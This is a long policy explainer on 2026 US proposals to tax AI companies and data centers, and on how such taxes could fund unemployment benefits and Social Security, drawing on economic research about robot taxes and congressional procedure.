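Warren also wants a stronger corporate minimum tax. Since 2023, companies that report more than $1 billion a year in profit to shareholders have had to pay at least 15 percent of that profit in tax, but they can still subtract the fast write-offs for equipment. Suppose a company reports $100 billion in profit after $16 billion of ordinary depreciation on $80 billion worth of new servers. For the minimum tax, it can deduct the full $80 billion instead of the $16 billion, which leaves $36 billion in profit and lowers the minimum from $15 billion to $5.4 billion. Warren doesn't explain how she would strengthen the tax, but ending this deduction would affect the companies building data centers more than almost anyone else.

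Warren would spend the money on universal health care, free education, apprenticeships, a jobs guarantee and better unemployment insurance. She doesn't mention pensions. Universal health care alone would cost far more than a modest tax on electricity could raise, so most of the money would have to come from the wealth and corporate taxes.

### What an electricity tax would cost

Other lawmakers have set out specific tax rates. In August, Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, proposed the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, which would tax data centers with a capacity above 1 megawatt at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, adopted a temporary surtax of 1.1 cents in June.

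Data centers run day and night, so a site that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours.

| Average power use | Electricity in a year | Tax at 1 cent | Tax at 1.1 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | 87.6 million kWh | $0.9 million | $1.0 million |
| 100 megawatts | 876 million kWh | $8.8 million | $9.6 million |
| 1,000 megawatts | 8.76 billion kWh | $87.6 million | $96.4 million |

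In a post quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Elizabeth Warren*, the senator compared one AI data center's electricity use to that of 100,000 households. At about 10,500 kilowatt-hours per home each year, the site would draw 120 megawatts, and a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would cost it $10.5 million a year.

The tax is a small expense for the operator. If the 100-megawatt site pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its power costs $70 million a year and the tax adds an eighth to that bill. But the chips and the building might cost another $800 million a year, so the tax would raise the total cost by 1 percent.

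The tax would also raise little nationally. American data centers used about 176 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, so a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would have raised $1.8 billion. Use has grown quickly since, but even double the 2023 amount would bring in only $3.5 billion. Salinas would divide the revenue equally among five funds, for conservation, housing, toxic waste cleanup, highways and energy technology.

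Virginia's tax is evidence that the industry can accept such a charge. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) calls the deal essentially what industry lobbyists asked for. The surtax lasts two years and can't raise more than $600 million a year, a limit the state would reach at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. In return, data centers keep their sales tax exemption on equipment until 2035. The exemption costs Virginia roughly three times as much as the surtax can raise.

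### What the meter can't see

A tax on electricity is relatively easy to collect. A company can book its profits in Ireland or change how it counts tokens, but it can't easily hide a building that uses as much power as a city, and the utility already meters the supply. Some operators generate their own power with gas turbines, and Virginia taxes that electricity too. The federal government has less information about electricity use than the states and utilities do. In March, Warren and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, pressed the federal Energy Information Administration to make data centers report their use every year (Office of Senator Warren, *Warren, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Push For Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements*, 2026).

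Electricity use, like a token count, doesn't show whether a computer is replacing a claims department or looking for new antibiotics. Training a model also uses a great deal of electricity months before anyone could lose a job to it.

The tax is tiny compared with the payroll tax it might be expected to replace. In the earlier example, a $5,000 AI service replaces a worker earning $50,000. If electricity makes up 8 percent of the service's price, roughly the share at the 100-megawatt site, the service uses about 5,000 kilowatt-hours. The tax on that is $50, while the lost payroll tax is $7,650. Recovering the full amount would take a tax of $1.53 per kilowatt-hour, about 19 times the price of the power, and any operator who could leave the country would.

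At 1 cent, few data centers would move because of the tax alone. But an insurer in Ohio that used a data center in Ontario would pay nothing, while Casar's tax on AI sales could still apply. More efficient chips would also reduce the tax on each task. That suits a tax meant to save power, but a fund for displaced workers would get less money for the same amount of automation.

The economist Brian Albrecht counts a tax on data center electricity as one form of "compute tax." His *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* calls such a tax "about as bad as a tax can be" by the usual standards of public finance. Economists made a similar objection to Casar's tax, that it falls on something businesses use in production. The objection is weaker for electricity, because a data center that strains the grid can raise its neighbors' costs, and a tax makes the data center take some of those costs into account.

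Warren writes that electricity costs for families near large data centers have risen by as much as 267 percent in five years. The figure matches one that Bloomberg published in 2025 for wholesale power, which is only part of a household's bill. A federal excise tax would send the money to the Treasury, and families would still have to pay their utility bills. Making data centers pay for the power lines and plants they need would help these families more directly. Lavelle (2026) reports in *Data center impact hotly contested in federal permitting fight* that a bipartisan bill would do this, though its opponents fear it would speed up the construction boom.

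### Wyden's tax on receipts

Wyden would instead tax data center operators' gross receipts, meaning all their revenue before costs. His staff set out the plan on 6 August in *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff, 2026), which describes an excise at a "low single-digit rate." The October announcement, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (Senate Finance Committee, 2026), confirms that operators would owe an excise but gives no rate.

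The next table applies an illustrative rate of 3 percent to the 100-megawatt site, first in a good year and then after a price war.

| | Good year | Price war |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts | $1,200 million | $900 million |
| Power, chips and building | $870 million | $870 million |
| Profit before tax | $330 million | $30 million |
| 3% tax on receipts | $36 million | $27 million |
| 1-cent electricity tax | $8.8 million | $8.8 million |
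| Ordinary 21% profit tax | $69 million | $6 million |

Wyden's tax would raise three to four times as much as the 1-cent electricity tax, but in the price war it would take 90 percent of the site's pre-tax profit. This is the Tax Foundation's main complaint. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson calculate that a 4 percent tax on receipts can amount to 40 or even 200 percent of net income, depending on a firm's expenses. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that if data centers are profitable, the government will collect a share through the income tax anyway. That is true of profitable operators in the long run, but write-offs can postpone the income tax for years while building continues, and Wyden wants steady revenue in the meantime.

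A tax on receipts would miss a company that runs its own AI in its own data center, because it sells no data center services. Wyden's staff would close this gap by setting a minimum figure for receipts, based on costs plus a profit margin. If the 100-megawatt site had costs of $870 million and the margin were 20 percent, its owner would owe tax on at least $1,044 million, which at 3 percent comes to about $31 million. The white paper doesn't specify the margin or the share of equipment costs to include, and those choices could affect the tax bill as much as the rate does.

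The minimum would apply to the biggest companies, for example those with more than $25 billion of data center assets. It would also apply to a data center that sells more than half its services to one very large customer, such as a company spending at least $2 billion a year on them. Without this second rule, an AI company could have a friendly developer own the building and charge the company an artificially low rent.

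The tax would exempt internet infrastructure, small corporate computer departments, and small local operators that don't sell to a hyperscaler, one of the few companies, such as Amazon or Microsoft, that run data centers on an enormous scale. All but the largest companies would owe less if they had equipment from before 2024. If a fifth of a site's assets dated from 2023, such an owner would owe a fifth less.

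The white paper would tax data centers in space on their services to American customers, but it leaves the treatment of foreign data centers on the ground for further thought. The foreign data centers are the more pressing problem. Lautz and colleagues warn that the tax could push construction abroad and draw other AI investment after it. Wyden's staff expect construction to continue because demand is so strong, and they want to consider how much obstacles other than tax would keep companies from leaving. Which prediction is right may depend on the tax rate.

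Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, supports Wyden's tax and has urged his staff to add a tax on electricity, with the rate adjusted when an operator lowers household power prices by at least 1 percent. That would link the tax to neighbors' power bills, which neither Warren's proposal nor Wyden's does.

### Ending the tax breaks

Wyden would also deny new data centers several tax breaks, including the immediate write-off for equipment, research credits and tax reductions for investing in poor areas known as opportunity zones. Ramzanali notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, though not all of that was for data centers.

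The Real Estate Roundtable, a property industry group, objects in Roundtable Weekly's *Senate Proposal Would Impose Tax Penalties on Data Centers* (2026) that these are "discriminatory tax penalties" because they would deny data centers rules that apply to other investments. This is a reasonable description of the change to the write-off, which most kinds of equipment qualify for. It is less convincing for opportunity zones, because Congress created those to bring work to poor neighborhoods and a finished data center employs few people.

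In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, which would end the write-off for AI data centers. Buildings with a high environmental rating would keep it. Lautz and colleagues estimate that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, starting with $6.9 billion in 2027. By 2034 it would be losing the government money, because companies would be taking the deductions they couldn't take earlier. The revenue could help start a program for displaced workers, but it couldn't support one permanently.

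Hawley, a Republican, told Roll Call in June that the push to tax AI companies was "not bad." Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation told the same outlet that the worst predictions about jobs "haven't really materialized." Democrats have not agreed on a plan. Wyden's was one of about half a dozen competing approaches in the party, according to NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges*.

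### A year of unemployment benefits

The second half of Wyden's package, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, would double unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Its co-sponsors are Warren, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer and Michael Bennet of Colorado. The draft would set national minimum standards for benefits, cover more kinds of workers and create an allowance for jobseekers who don't qualify now, including gig workers. The committee's announcement doesn't include the weekly amounts or the unemployment rate that would trigger the extra weeks. Kelly's proposal, by comparison, would require benefits of at least 75 percent of earlier wages but end them after 26 weeks.

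If AI eliminates jobs gradually, the usefulness of the longer benefits will depend on what triggers them. Under the existing federal program, extra weeks normally begin in a state when at least 5 percent of insured workers are drawing benefits and that share is at least 20 percent higher than its average over the previous two years. If the share rose from 5.0 to 5.4 and then 5.8 percent in successive years, the last figure would be only 12 percent above the earlier average, so the extra weeks would not begin under this trigger, even though unemployment was high and rising. States can add a second trigger based on total unemployment, but it also requires a rise over earlier years.

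National figures can also hide heavy losses in a few occupations. If a million office workers lost their jobs and nobody else did, the unemployment rate would rise from 4.1 percent to about 4.7 percent.

Wyden proposes a separate program for such workers, called Transition Wages, which would support people displaced by AI while they retrain for better-paid jobs. Running it would require deciding whose job AI had taken. A similar government program for workers who lost jobs to imports had to investigate each group's claim that trade was to blame. Claims about AI would be harder to investigate because imports appear in customs records, while a company that stops hiring after it buys an AI service leaves much less evidence.

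Wyden presents the data center excise as a way to pay for help to workers, but he released the tax and the benefits plan as separate drafts. The benefits plan builds on his 2025 bill, which, according to its text, would have had the federal government pay the full cost of extended benefits; states now usually pay half. If a million people each drew 26 extra weeks at $500 a week, the cost would be $13 billion. To raise that in one year, a 3 percent excise would need $433 billion of taxable receipts. The tax could cover the cost with much lower annual receipts if Congress saved the revenue between recessions.

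The announcement doesn't mention Social Security, but longer unemployment benefits could affect some people's pensions. Americans can claim a retirement pension at 62, but for those born in 1960 or later, it is 30 percent smaller for life than if they wait until 67. A 62-year-old who loses a job and runs out of unemployment benefits may have to claim immediately. With enough extra weeks of benefits to wait until 63, someone entitled to $2,000 a month at 67 would receive $1,500 instead of $1,400. Social Security would pay the larger amount for one year less, so its long-run cost would hardly change.

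## The White House, congressional Republicans and the November 2026 election

Casar, Kelly, Sanders, Warren and Wyden wrote their plans while Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress. Democrats won both houses in November 2026 and will take control in January, but President Trump can still veto any tax they pass. His administration has said far more about regulating AI than about taxing it, and a government's position on regulation doesn't determine its position on taxation.

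### What the White House asked Congress for

In March 2026, the White House set out the laws it wanted in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The framework has no legal force and gives federal agencies no orders, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, an explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University research center.

The framework mentions taxes only once, in a request for grants, tax incentives and technical help so that more small businesses can use AI. A dental practice that bought an AI receptionist might get a tax break, while under Gates's levy it would owe payroll tax on the receptionist's work. For workers, the White House recommends adding AI training to existing education and apprenticeship programs and expanding federal research into how AI changes the tasks people do. It doesn't propose income support for people who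 lose their jobs.

The White House asked for some new rules in its framework. Services that children are likely to use would have to check users' ages and include features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Congress would also have to ensure that new data centers didn't raise household electricity bills, a goal Warren shares. But the White House opposed creating any new federal body to regulate AI. Existing agencies would regulate it in their own fields, and the industry would write standards for itself.

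The framework would eliminate many state AI laws. The administration began this effort with a December 2025 executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. The order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to AlgeriaTech's *Washington Draws a Line on State AI Regulation* (2026). Courts can strike down only laws that conflict with the Constitution or existing federal law, so the framework asks Congress to override the rest.

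Under the framework, states could still enforce general laws against fraud, protect children and consumers, and decide where data centers go. They could not regulate AI development or punish a developer because someone else used its model to break the law. They also shouldn't "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be legal without it. Whether that would stop a state from taxing AI tokens depends on how Congress writes the law.

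### Voluntary tests and a compulsory shutdown

In May, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Trump was about to sign an order on the subject later that month but postponed the ceremony because he worried that such a policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to O'Brien's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June. It asks companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in the earlier version, Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports.

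The White House begins its order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), by refusing to stifle AI with "overly burdensome regulation." But Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) calls the order a shift from the administration's hands-off approach. Companies can decline the tests of new models, and the order bars officials from making the tests a licensing requirement.

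The White House finished the detailed testing framework in early August and kept it private. Smaller AI companies objected, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Some companies working with open-weight models don't know whether they can submit them, and they fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. During the 30-day review, the developer's employees would reportedly have only limited access to the model.

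The administration has also used compulsion. In June it issued an emergency export control directive that forced Anthropic to suspend worldwide access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump hints at public 'contribution' from US AI firms, sparking speculation*). Barring a company from offering a product is a heavier burden than a 3 percent tax on its sales, because the company then earns nothing from that product.

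| Subject | Administration's position | Does it bind AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Services used by children | Age checks and safety features | Only if Congress passes a law |
| State rules on AI development | Congress should override them | No, it removes rules |
| New federal AI regulator | Opposed | No |
| Tests before release | Voluntary, up to 30 days | No |
| Foreign access to the newest models | Export controls | Yes |
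| Tax | Incentives for small businesses that use AI | No |

The claim that the White House wants "full deregulation" is wrong about its policy as a whole but nearly right about the rules for developing AI. If Congress adopted the framework, states could not regulate development, no new federal body would do so, and developers could still refuse the government's tests.

Trump's remarks vary more than the documents do. In July he said "We're going to have guardrails," according to Chow. On 14 September he dismissed calls for stronger guardrails and said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT," according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Someone who heard only the September remark could reasonably conclude that he wanted no rules.

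### Gates against voluntary testing

Gates thinks voluntary testing achieves almost nothing. In an interview with GeekWire, he asked what threshold the government was testing for and "what is the action taken when you cross that threshold?" He wants compulsory monitoring of any model, free or commercial, that can design new molecules, because someone could use it to create a disease. In a New York Times interview, which The Philadelphia Inquirer also published as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he rejected self-regulation for what he called the most dangerous tool ever invented.

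In September Trump called claims that AI could seriously harm people a "hoax." According to CBS News' *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot* (2026), Gates replied that Trump, like most people, was still asking, "Isn't this just like the technologies of the past?"

That question connects the argument about safety with the one about taxes, because Gates's levy would have little lost tax revenue to replace if AI creates new jobs as earlier technologies did. The two disputes could still be resolved differently, because how dangerous an AI model is doesn't determine how many workers it replaces, and even a perfectly safe one could replace millions.

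On 25 September Trump said he would appoint an AI adviser and create an "AI force," but didn't explain how either would work (The Straits Times, *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar*, 2026). Four days later he announced an accord with the leaders of AI companies that includes internal and external reviews of the technology (Scripps News, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). External reviews address part of Gates's criticism, since someone outside the company would look at its models, but they leave open his question about what happens when a model fails.

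In early October, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led talks with China on AI safety, criticized AI "alarmism" but accepted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). Gates told GeekWire in August that he didn't know whom to talk to at the White House.

### Growth, China and the payroll tax

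The administration's opposition to an AI tax can be inferred more easily from its policies than from its statements. Its economic officials mostly talk about growth. Bessent said in May that the countries that use AI most effectively will "shape the next era of growth," according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Concludes the Artificial Intelligence Innovation Series* (2026). Mike Crapo, the Idaho Republican who chairs the Senate Finance Committee until January, said at a hearing with Bessent that the business tax breaks Republicans made permanent in 2025 were already increasing investment, according to Rev's transcript, *Senate Finance Committee Hearing*. A tax on AI would work against those breaks, which include expensing.

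Faster wage growth could raise more money for pensions than a small tax on AI. The Social Security tax raises about $1.3 trillion a year from wages. If AI made taxable wages grow one percentage point faster for ten years, they would end up about 10 percent higher, and the same tax would raise roughly $140 billion more a year, based on today's revenue. Casar's 3 percent tax would need AI sales of about $4.7 trillion a year to raise that much.

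By the same arithmetic, a tax that slowed growth could cost Social Security most of the money it raised. Suppose AI sales reach $1 trillion a year and Congress gives Social Security all $30 billion from the 3 percent tax. If the tax also slowed wage growth by 0.2 percentage points a year for ten years, Social Security would lose about $26 billion a year in payroll tax.

For that to happen, though, the tax would have to reduce workers' pay by about $210 billion a year, seven times what it raised. A 3 percent tax seems unlikely to do that. Such a loss seems more plausible under Sanders's plan to take half of every large AI company, which could deter investors altogether. The growth argument also works only if AI raises wages and not just profits. Even then, higher wages eventually lead to higher pensions, so the trust funds keep only part of the gain.

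Senator Mike Rounds, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call that AI is spurring growth "at a pace that we've never seen before," and that he would rather have decisions about the technology made in America than in China. He warns that taxing AI development would send it elsewhere. That argument is strongest against a tax on data centers, because a company can build its next one in Canada, and weaker against a tax on sales to American customers, which foreign companies could owe too.

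Rounds also expects a tax to slow development even if nobody moves. A developer with $50 billion in sales would pay $1.5 billion a year at 3 percent, money it could spend on chips and researchers. Whether a slowdown would let China catch up depends on how far ahead American companies are. Trump said in November that the United States was 10 years ahead of China in chipmaking. If that lead is even half as long, a tax of this size wouldn't end it, though Chinese companies could be much closer in AI models.

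Some opponents of an AI tax would prefer to wait. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely, Roll Call reports. Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation suggested to the same outlet that Congress should choose tax reforms that make sense whether or not AI transforms the economy. Such reforms might raise far too little if the job losses did come, but Congress would then have better evidence about what to tax.

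### Republicans who would ask more of AI companies

Josh Hawley called taxing AI companies "not bad" as part of a broader complaint about the industry. He wants working people to have a say in how companies adopt AI and whether data centers come to their towns. He also told Roll Call that Congress should think about "other ways" to make AI companies work for the public good. His comments don't rule out a tax, but he didn't endorse a particular one.

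Republicans also disagree about regulation. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee published a draft AI bill two days before the White House released its framework. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) finds that her draft generally follows the framework's priorities but differs on copyright and developers' liability. A Republican could vote for stricter liability and against every AI tax, though Hawley's remarks suggest that some might consider both stricter liability and a tax.

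Trump has repeatedly said that AI companies should give the public something. On 6 July he predicted that technology companies "making tremendous amounts of money" would make "a contribution to the people of our country," according to Chow. He told Bessent, "You know what I'm talking about," and declined to explain. A month earlier he had described public stakes in the companies as a partnership.

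The government already has a claim on some AI revenue. In December 2025 Trump said it would take 25 percent of Nvidia's sales of an advanced chip to approved customers in China. The rate is more than eight times Casar's starting rate, though it applies to chips sold to one country, not to AI use in the United States. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the legal form of the charge matters. Wyden and Representative Richard Neal began investigating the arrangement on 12 November, according to the Senate Finance Committee.

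On 20 November Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centers in other countries. "We're going to put a tremendous tax on them," he said, according to Rainey (2026) in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies*. He gave no rate and said he hadn't discussed the idea with his staff. He wants the most advanced AI to remain in American hands, and he didn't mention pensions or displaced workers when explaining the tax.

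A tax like that would weaken Rounds's objection to taxing data centers at home. At a 3 percent rate, Wyden's tax would cost the 100-megawatt data center in the earlier example $36 million a year, which the owner could avoid by building in Canada. A larger tax on the Canadian site would remove that advantage. But American companies also build abroad to serve customers there. If Microsoft had to pay the tax on a data center in Germany and a German rival didn't, the rival could offer German hospitals a lower price.

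At the same news conference, Trump urged American towns to welcome data centers and bargain with the companies that build them. "They have plenty of money. Take it," he said. He seems to object less to taking money from AI companies than to a general tax written by Congress. A general tax would be a more reliable source of pension funding than a deal, because it brings in money until Congress repeals it, while a voluntary contribution can end when a company changes its mind or a new president takes office.

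### The new chairmen

Voters in the November election showed considerable hostility to the rapid construction of data centers, according to Rainey. The new Congress takes office on 3 January, and its Democratic majorities will choose which tax bills come to a vote.

Neal, a Massachusetts Democrat, is in line to chair the House Ways and Means Committee for the second time, according to Bramwell's *House Ways and Means Chairmanship Puts Richard Neal at Center* (2026). The committee considers tax bills first and also handles Social Security, so Neal could take up an AI tax and the pension shortfall together. Wyden is expected to chair the Senate Finance Committee, according to OPB's *Democrats will try to roll back Medicaid cuts, stop tariffs* (2026). As chairman, he would largely decide what the committee considers, which would give his data center tax an advantage over the other plans.

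The first priorities Democrats announced were mostly issues other than taxing AI and robots. House leaders emphasized health care early, according to ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026), and also want to end the war with Iran. Wyden plans to reverse Medicaid cuts and stop Trump's tariffs. His committee agenda, published the day after the election, focuses on affordability for families and oversight of corporations, according to Elmer's *Sen. Wyden outlines Democratic Finance Committee agenda for upcoming Congress* (2026).

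Democrats who want to reverse the Medicaid cuts and end the tariffs will need new taxes. The 2025 tax act cut federal Medicaid spending by around $900 billion over ten years, and ending the tariffs would reduce federal revenue. This could help the case for an AI tax, since a tax on large technology companies may be easier to defend than one on households. But any of its revenue spent on Medicaid would not be available for retraining or pensions.

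Colgren (2026), in *2026 Midterm Elections Shift Control of Congress, Reshaping Tax Policy Outlook*, expects the new balance of power to make sweeping tax legislation harder to pass but leave room for narrower bipartisan measures. One candidate is the bipartisan bill on data centers' power costs, because Hawley, Warren and the White House, in its framework, all want to protect families from those costs. The money would go to the grid, however, rather than to pensions or the safety net.

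### What budget reconciliation allows

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Budget reconciliation is a procedure that limits debate on bills about taxes, spending and federal borrowing, so a simple majority can pass them. The House and Senate first have to agree on a budget resolution that tells committees how much to raise or save. Democrats used the procedure in 2022 to create the corporate minimum tax that Warren wants to strengthen, and Republicans used it to pass the 2025 tax act.

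The Byrd rule restricts what a reconciliation bill can contain. Each provision has to change federal revenue or spending, and the change can't be merely incidental to some other policy. A tax on AI sales, data center receipts or excess profits would probably qualify, but the instructions in Sanders's bill about what company directors should value probably wouldn't, because they mainly concern how companies are run.

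A reconciliation bill also can't increase deficits after the years its budget covers, usually ten. That could be a problem for Mark Warner's bill to end the write-off for AI data centers, which would be losing revenue by 2034. Congress could solve this by combining the bill with a tax that keeps raising revenue, such as Wyden's excise.

The Byrd rule also keeps Social Security out of reconciliation bills. Congress could use reconciliation to create an AI tax by a simple majority and send the revenue to the Treasury's general account. But if the bill also assigned the money to the Social Security trust funds, any senator could object, and supporters would probably need 60 votes to keep that provision.

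Republicans faced the same limit in 2025. Trump had promised to end the income tax on Social Security benefits. The act instead gave many people aged 65 and over a temporary income tax deduction of up to $6,000, whether or not they receive a pension. The deduction lowered the trust funds' income only indirectly, through the tax on benefits. An AI tax could add to the trust funds indirectly only through the payroll tax on any jobs it paid for.

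The ban on changing Social Security through reconciliation doesn't cover Medicare. Democrats could probably use reconciliation to give AI revenue to Medicare's hospital fund, which also depends on the payroll tax. That would help pay for older people's care but not their pensions.

| Route | Votes in the House | Votes in the Senate | Can it change Social Security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill | Majority | 60 to end debate | Yes |
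| Reconciliation bill | Majority | Majority | No |
| Overriding a veto | Two thirds | Two thirds | Only if the vetoed bill did |

### The president's signature

Reconciliation lets a bill pass the Senate over the minority's opposition, but the president can still veto it. In January 2016 President Obama vetoed a reconciliation bill that would have repealed much of his health care law. Republicans controlled both houses, but only 241 representatives voted to override him, well short of two thirds. If everyone votes, an override takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need many Republicans to join them. Hawley's "not bad" is much weaker than a commitment to override a president of his own party.

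Democrats could put an AI tax in a larger bill that Trump wanted to sign, such as one containing his tax on foreign data centers. He might accept a domestic charge more readily if he could present it as the companies' contribution to the public. In return, he could ask for a major concession, the federal override of state AI laws. A Democrat who wanted both a tax and strict safety rules would then have to decide which mattered more.

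They could also pass a tax they knew Trump would veto, to show voters what they would do with a Democratic president. In the December letter to the new Congress, Gates asked for tax rules that favor employment, but the letter is vague enough to support either approach. Trump's term ends in January 2029. On both official projections, Social Security's retirement fund will last at least three years after that, so his successor may have to decide how to fill it.

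## What economic research and earlier attempts say about taxing robots

Economists who oppose a robot tax often rely on a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. Under the theorem, a government should tax what people earn and buy, but not the goods, such as robots, that businesses use to make other goods. Later research has found several exceptions, though most of them justify a much smaller tax than the one Gates described to Klein.

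### Why economists prefer not to tax machines

Suppose a bakery can pay a worker $20 an hour to pack bread or lease a machine to do it for $19. A 10 percent tax on the machine raises its cost to $20.90, so the bakery keeps the worker. The government collects nothing from the tax, and packing the bread costs $1 an hour more than it needs to. A tax on bread would bring in money however the bakery packed it, and the bakery would still choose the cheaper method.

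The theorem assumes that the government can compensate the packer who loses the job in another way. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017) explain in *Should Robots be Taxed?* that the theorem requires enough separate taxes to change every relative price in the economy. The government would need to be able to tax packers and engineers at different rates even when they earned the same amount. It could then let the bakery lease the machine and cut packers' taxes. Actual income taxes, however, generally treat people with equal incomes alike. The theorem also assumes competitive markets, no costs to outsiders that prices leave out, and no untaxed profits above the normal return on investment.

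Even under a uniform income tax, a robot tax is justified only if it changes relative pay. If packers and engineers could do each other's jobs equally well, the tax would make production more expensive without narrowing the pay gap between them.

### Taxing robots until today's workers retire

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, robots replace routine workers, such as machine operators, and make non-routine workers, such as engineers, more productive. A tax on robots therefore raises the pay of routine workers relative to that of non-routine workers.

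The government could try to help routine workers through the income tax instead, but it knows only what people earn, not which kind of worker they are. Suppose it offers generous support to anyone earning $30,000. A machine operator on $20 an hour has to work 1,500 hours a year to earn that much, while an engineer on $100 an hour needs only 300. If the support is too generous, some engineers will cut their hours and claim it. Narrowing the pay gap makes cutting hours less tempting, so the government can afford to give routine workers more.

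In the full model, people choose an occupation before they start work and can never change it. Robots get cheaper over time, and young people respond by learning non-routine skills. The best tax is 7 percent of a robot's price in the first decade, 3 percent in the second and 1 percent in the third. It then falls to zero, because the workers who chose their occupations before robots became cheap have retired by then.

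The first decade's tax on a $50,000 robot would be $3,500. Gates's levy in the earlier example came to $38,250 for a robot that did a $50,000 job for five years.

Workers can probably change jobs more easily than the model assumes. A 35-year-old machine operator can often retrain, and the easier that is, the weaker the case for the tax. The policy also depends on the government keeping its promise to phase the tax out. Each decade some routine workers will be unable to change jobs, and a government that cares about them will want to keep taxing robots to help them. If young people expect that, fewer will learn non-routine skills.

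AI may also affect different workers from those the model assumes. If it replaces well-paid lawyers and programmers while plumbers keep their jobs, taxing it could protect the better-off group. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) adapts a related model to this case and finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers and others in cognitive jobs start to consider switching to manual ones. Given how fast AI is improving, that could happen soon.

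### A formula for the tax rate

Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning of MIT avoid most of these assumptions about who does what. In the April 2022 version of *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2022) derive a formula that needs only the measured effect of robots on wages, plus some facts about taxes and earnings. For each part of the wage distribution, it multiplies four numbers, and the sum of the results is the tax rate:

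*income tax rate × (earnings ÷ total spending on robots) × response of work to pay × effect of robots on the pay gap*

The wage data come from comparing local areas in the United States that gained more industrial robots between 1990 and 2007 with areas that gained fewer. On average, 10 percent more robots widened the pay gap between neighboring tenths of the workforce by about 0.05 percent. Total earnings were 245 times what firms spent on robots. Based on these numbers, the best tax on robots is 4.28 percent of their price, or between 3.78 and 6.42 percent under other reasonable assumptions. Dizikes (2022) gives a lower range of 1 to 3.7 percent in *Should we tax robots?*, an MIT News article about the published study. On a $50,000 robot, the tax would be $500 at the lowest of these rates and $3,210 at the highest.

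Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off." He and Costinot also found that the tax rate can fall as robots become cheaper and more common, even while inequality rises, because each additional robot then widens the pay gap less. In their simulations, a tax on machines improves people's welfare only a little, even when the income tax is badly designed, and fixing the income tax can improve it much more.

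The formula could give an even lower rate for AI. Companies are expected to invest nearly $600 billion in AI in the United States this year, and American earnings are only around 20 times that amount. If nothing else in the formula changed, the rate would be about 0.35 percent. It would stay at 4.28 percent only if AI affected the pay gap about 12 times as strongly as robots did. If AI narrowed the gap, the rate would be negative, making it a subsidy.

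The formula's main weakness is that it leaves out unemployment. Costinot and Werning assume that people can always find work at the going wage and choose their hours. But Dizikes reports that one of the studies they draw on found that each robot added in manufacturing replaced about 3.3 workers. The change in wages greatly understates the loss to a worker who can't find another job.

### Does the tax code cause too much automation?

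Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) focus mainly on employment in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, which examines whether American taxes push firms to automate too much. They estimate that the effective tax rate on labor is 25.5 to 33.5 percent. The rate on equipment and software was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax act. About half of the decline came from faster write-offs. Congress made full expensing permanent in 2025, so the rate has probably stayed low.

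| | Labor | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rate in the 2010s | 25.5–33.5% | 10% (equipment and software) |
| Best rate in the model | 18.2% | 26.7% |

In the model, a lower tax on labor is best because employment is already too low for other reasons, such as the way employers and workers bargain over pay. Moving to the best rates would raise employment by 4 percent. Congress would then have no reason to tax automation separately, because the prices of labor and machines would reflect their value to society.

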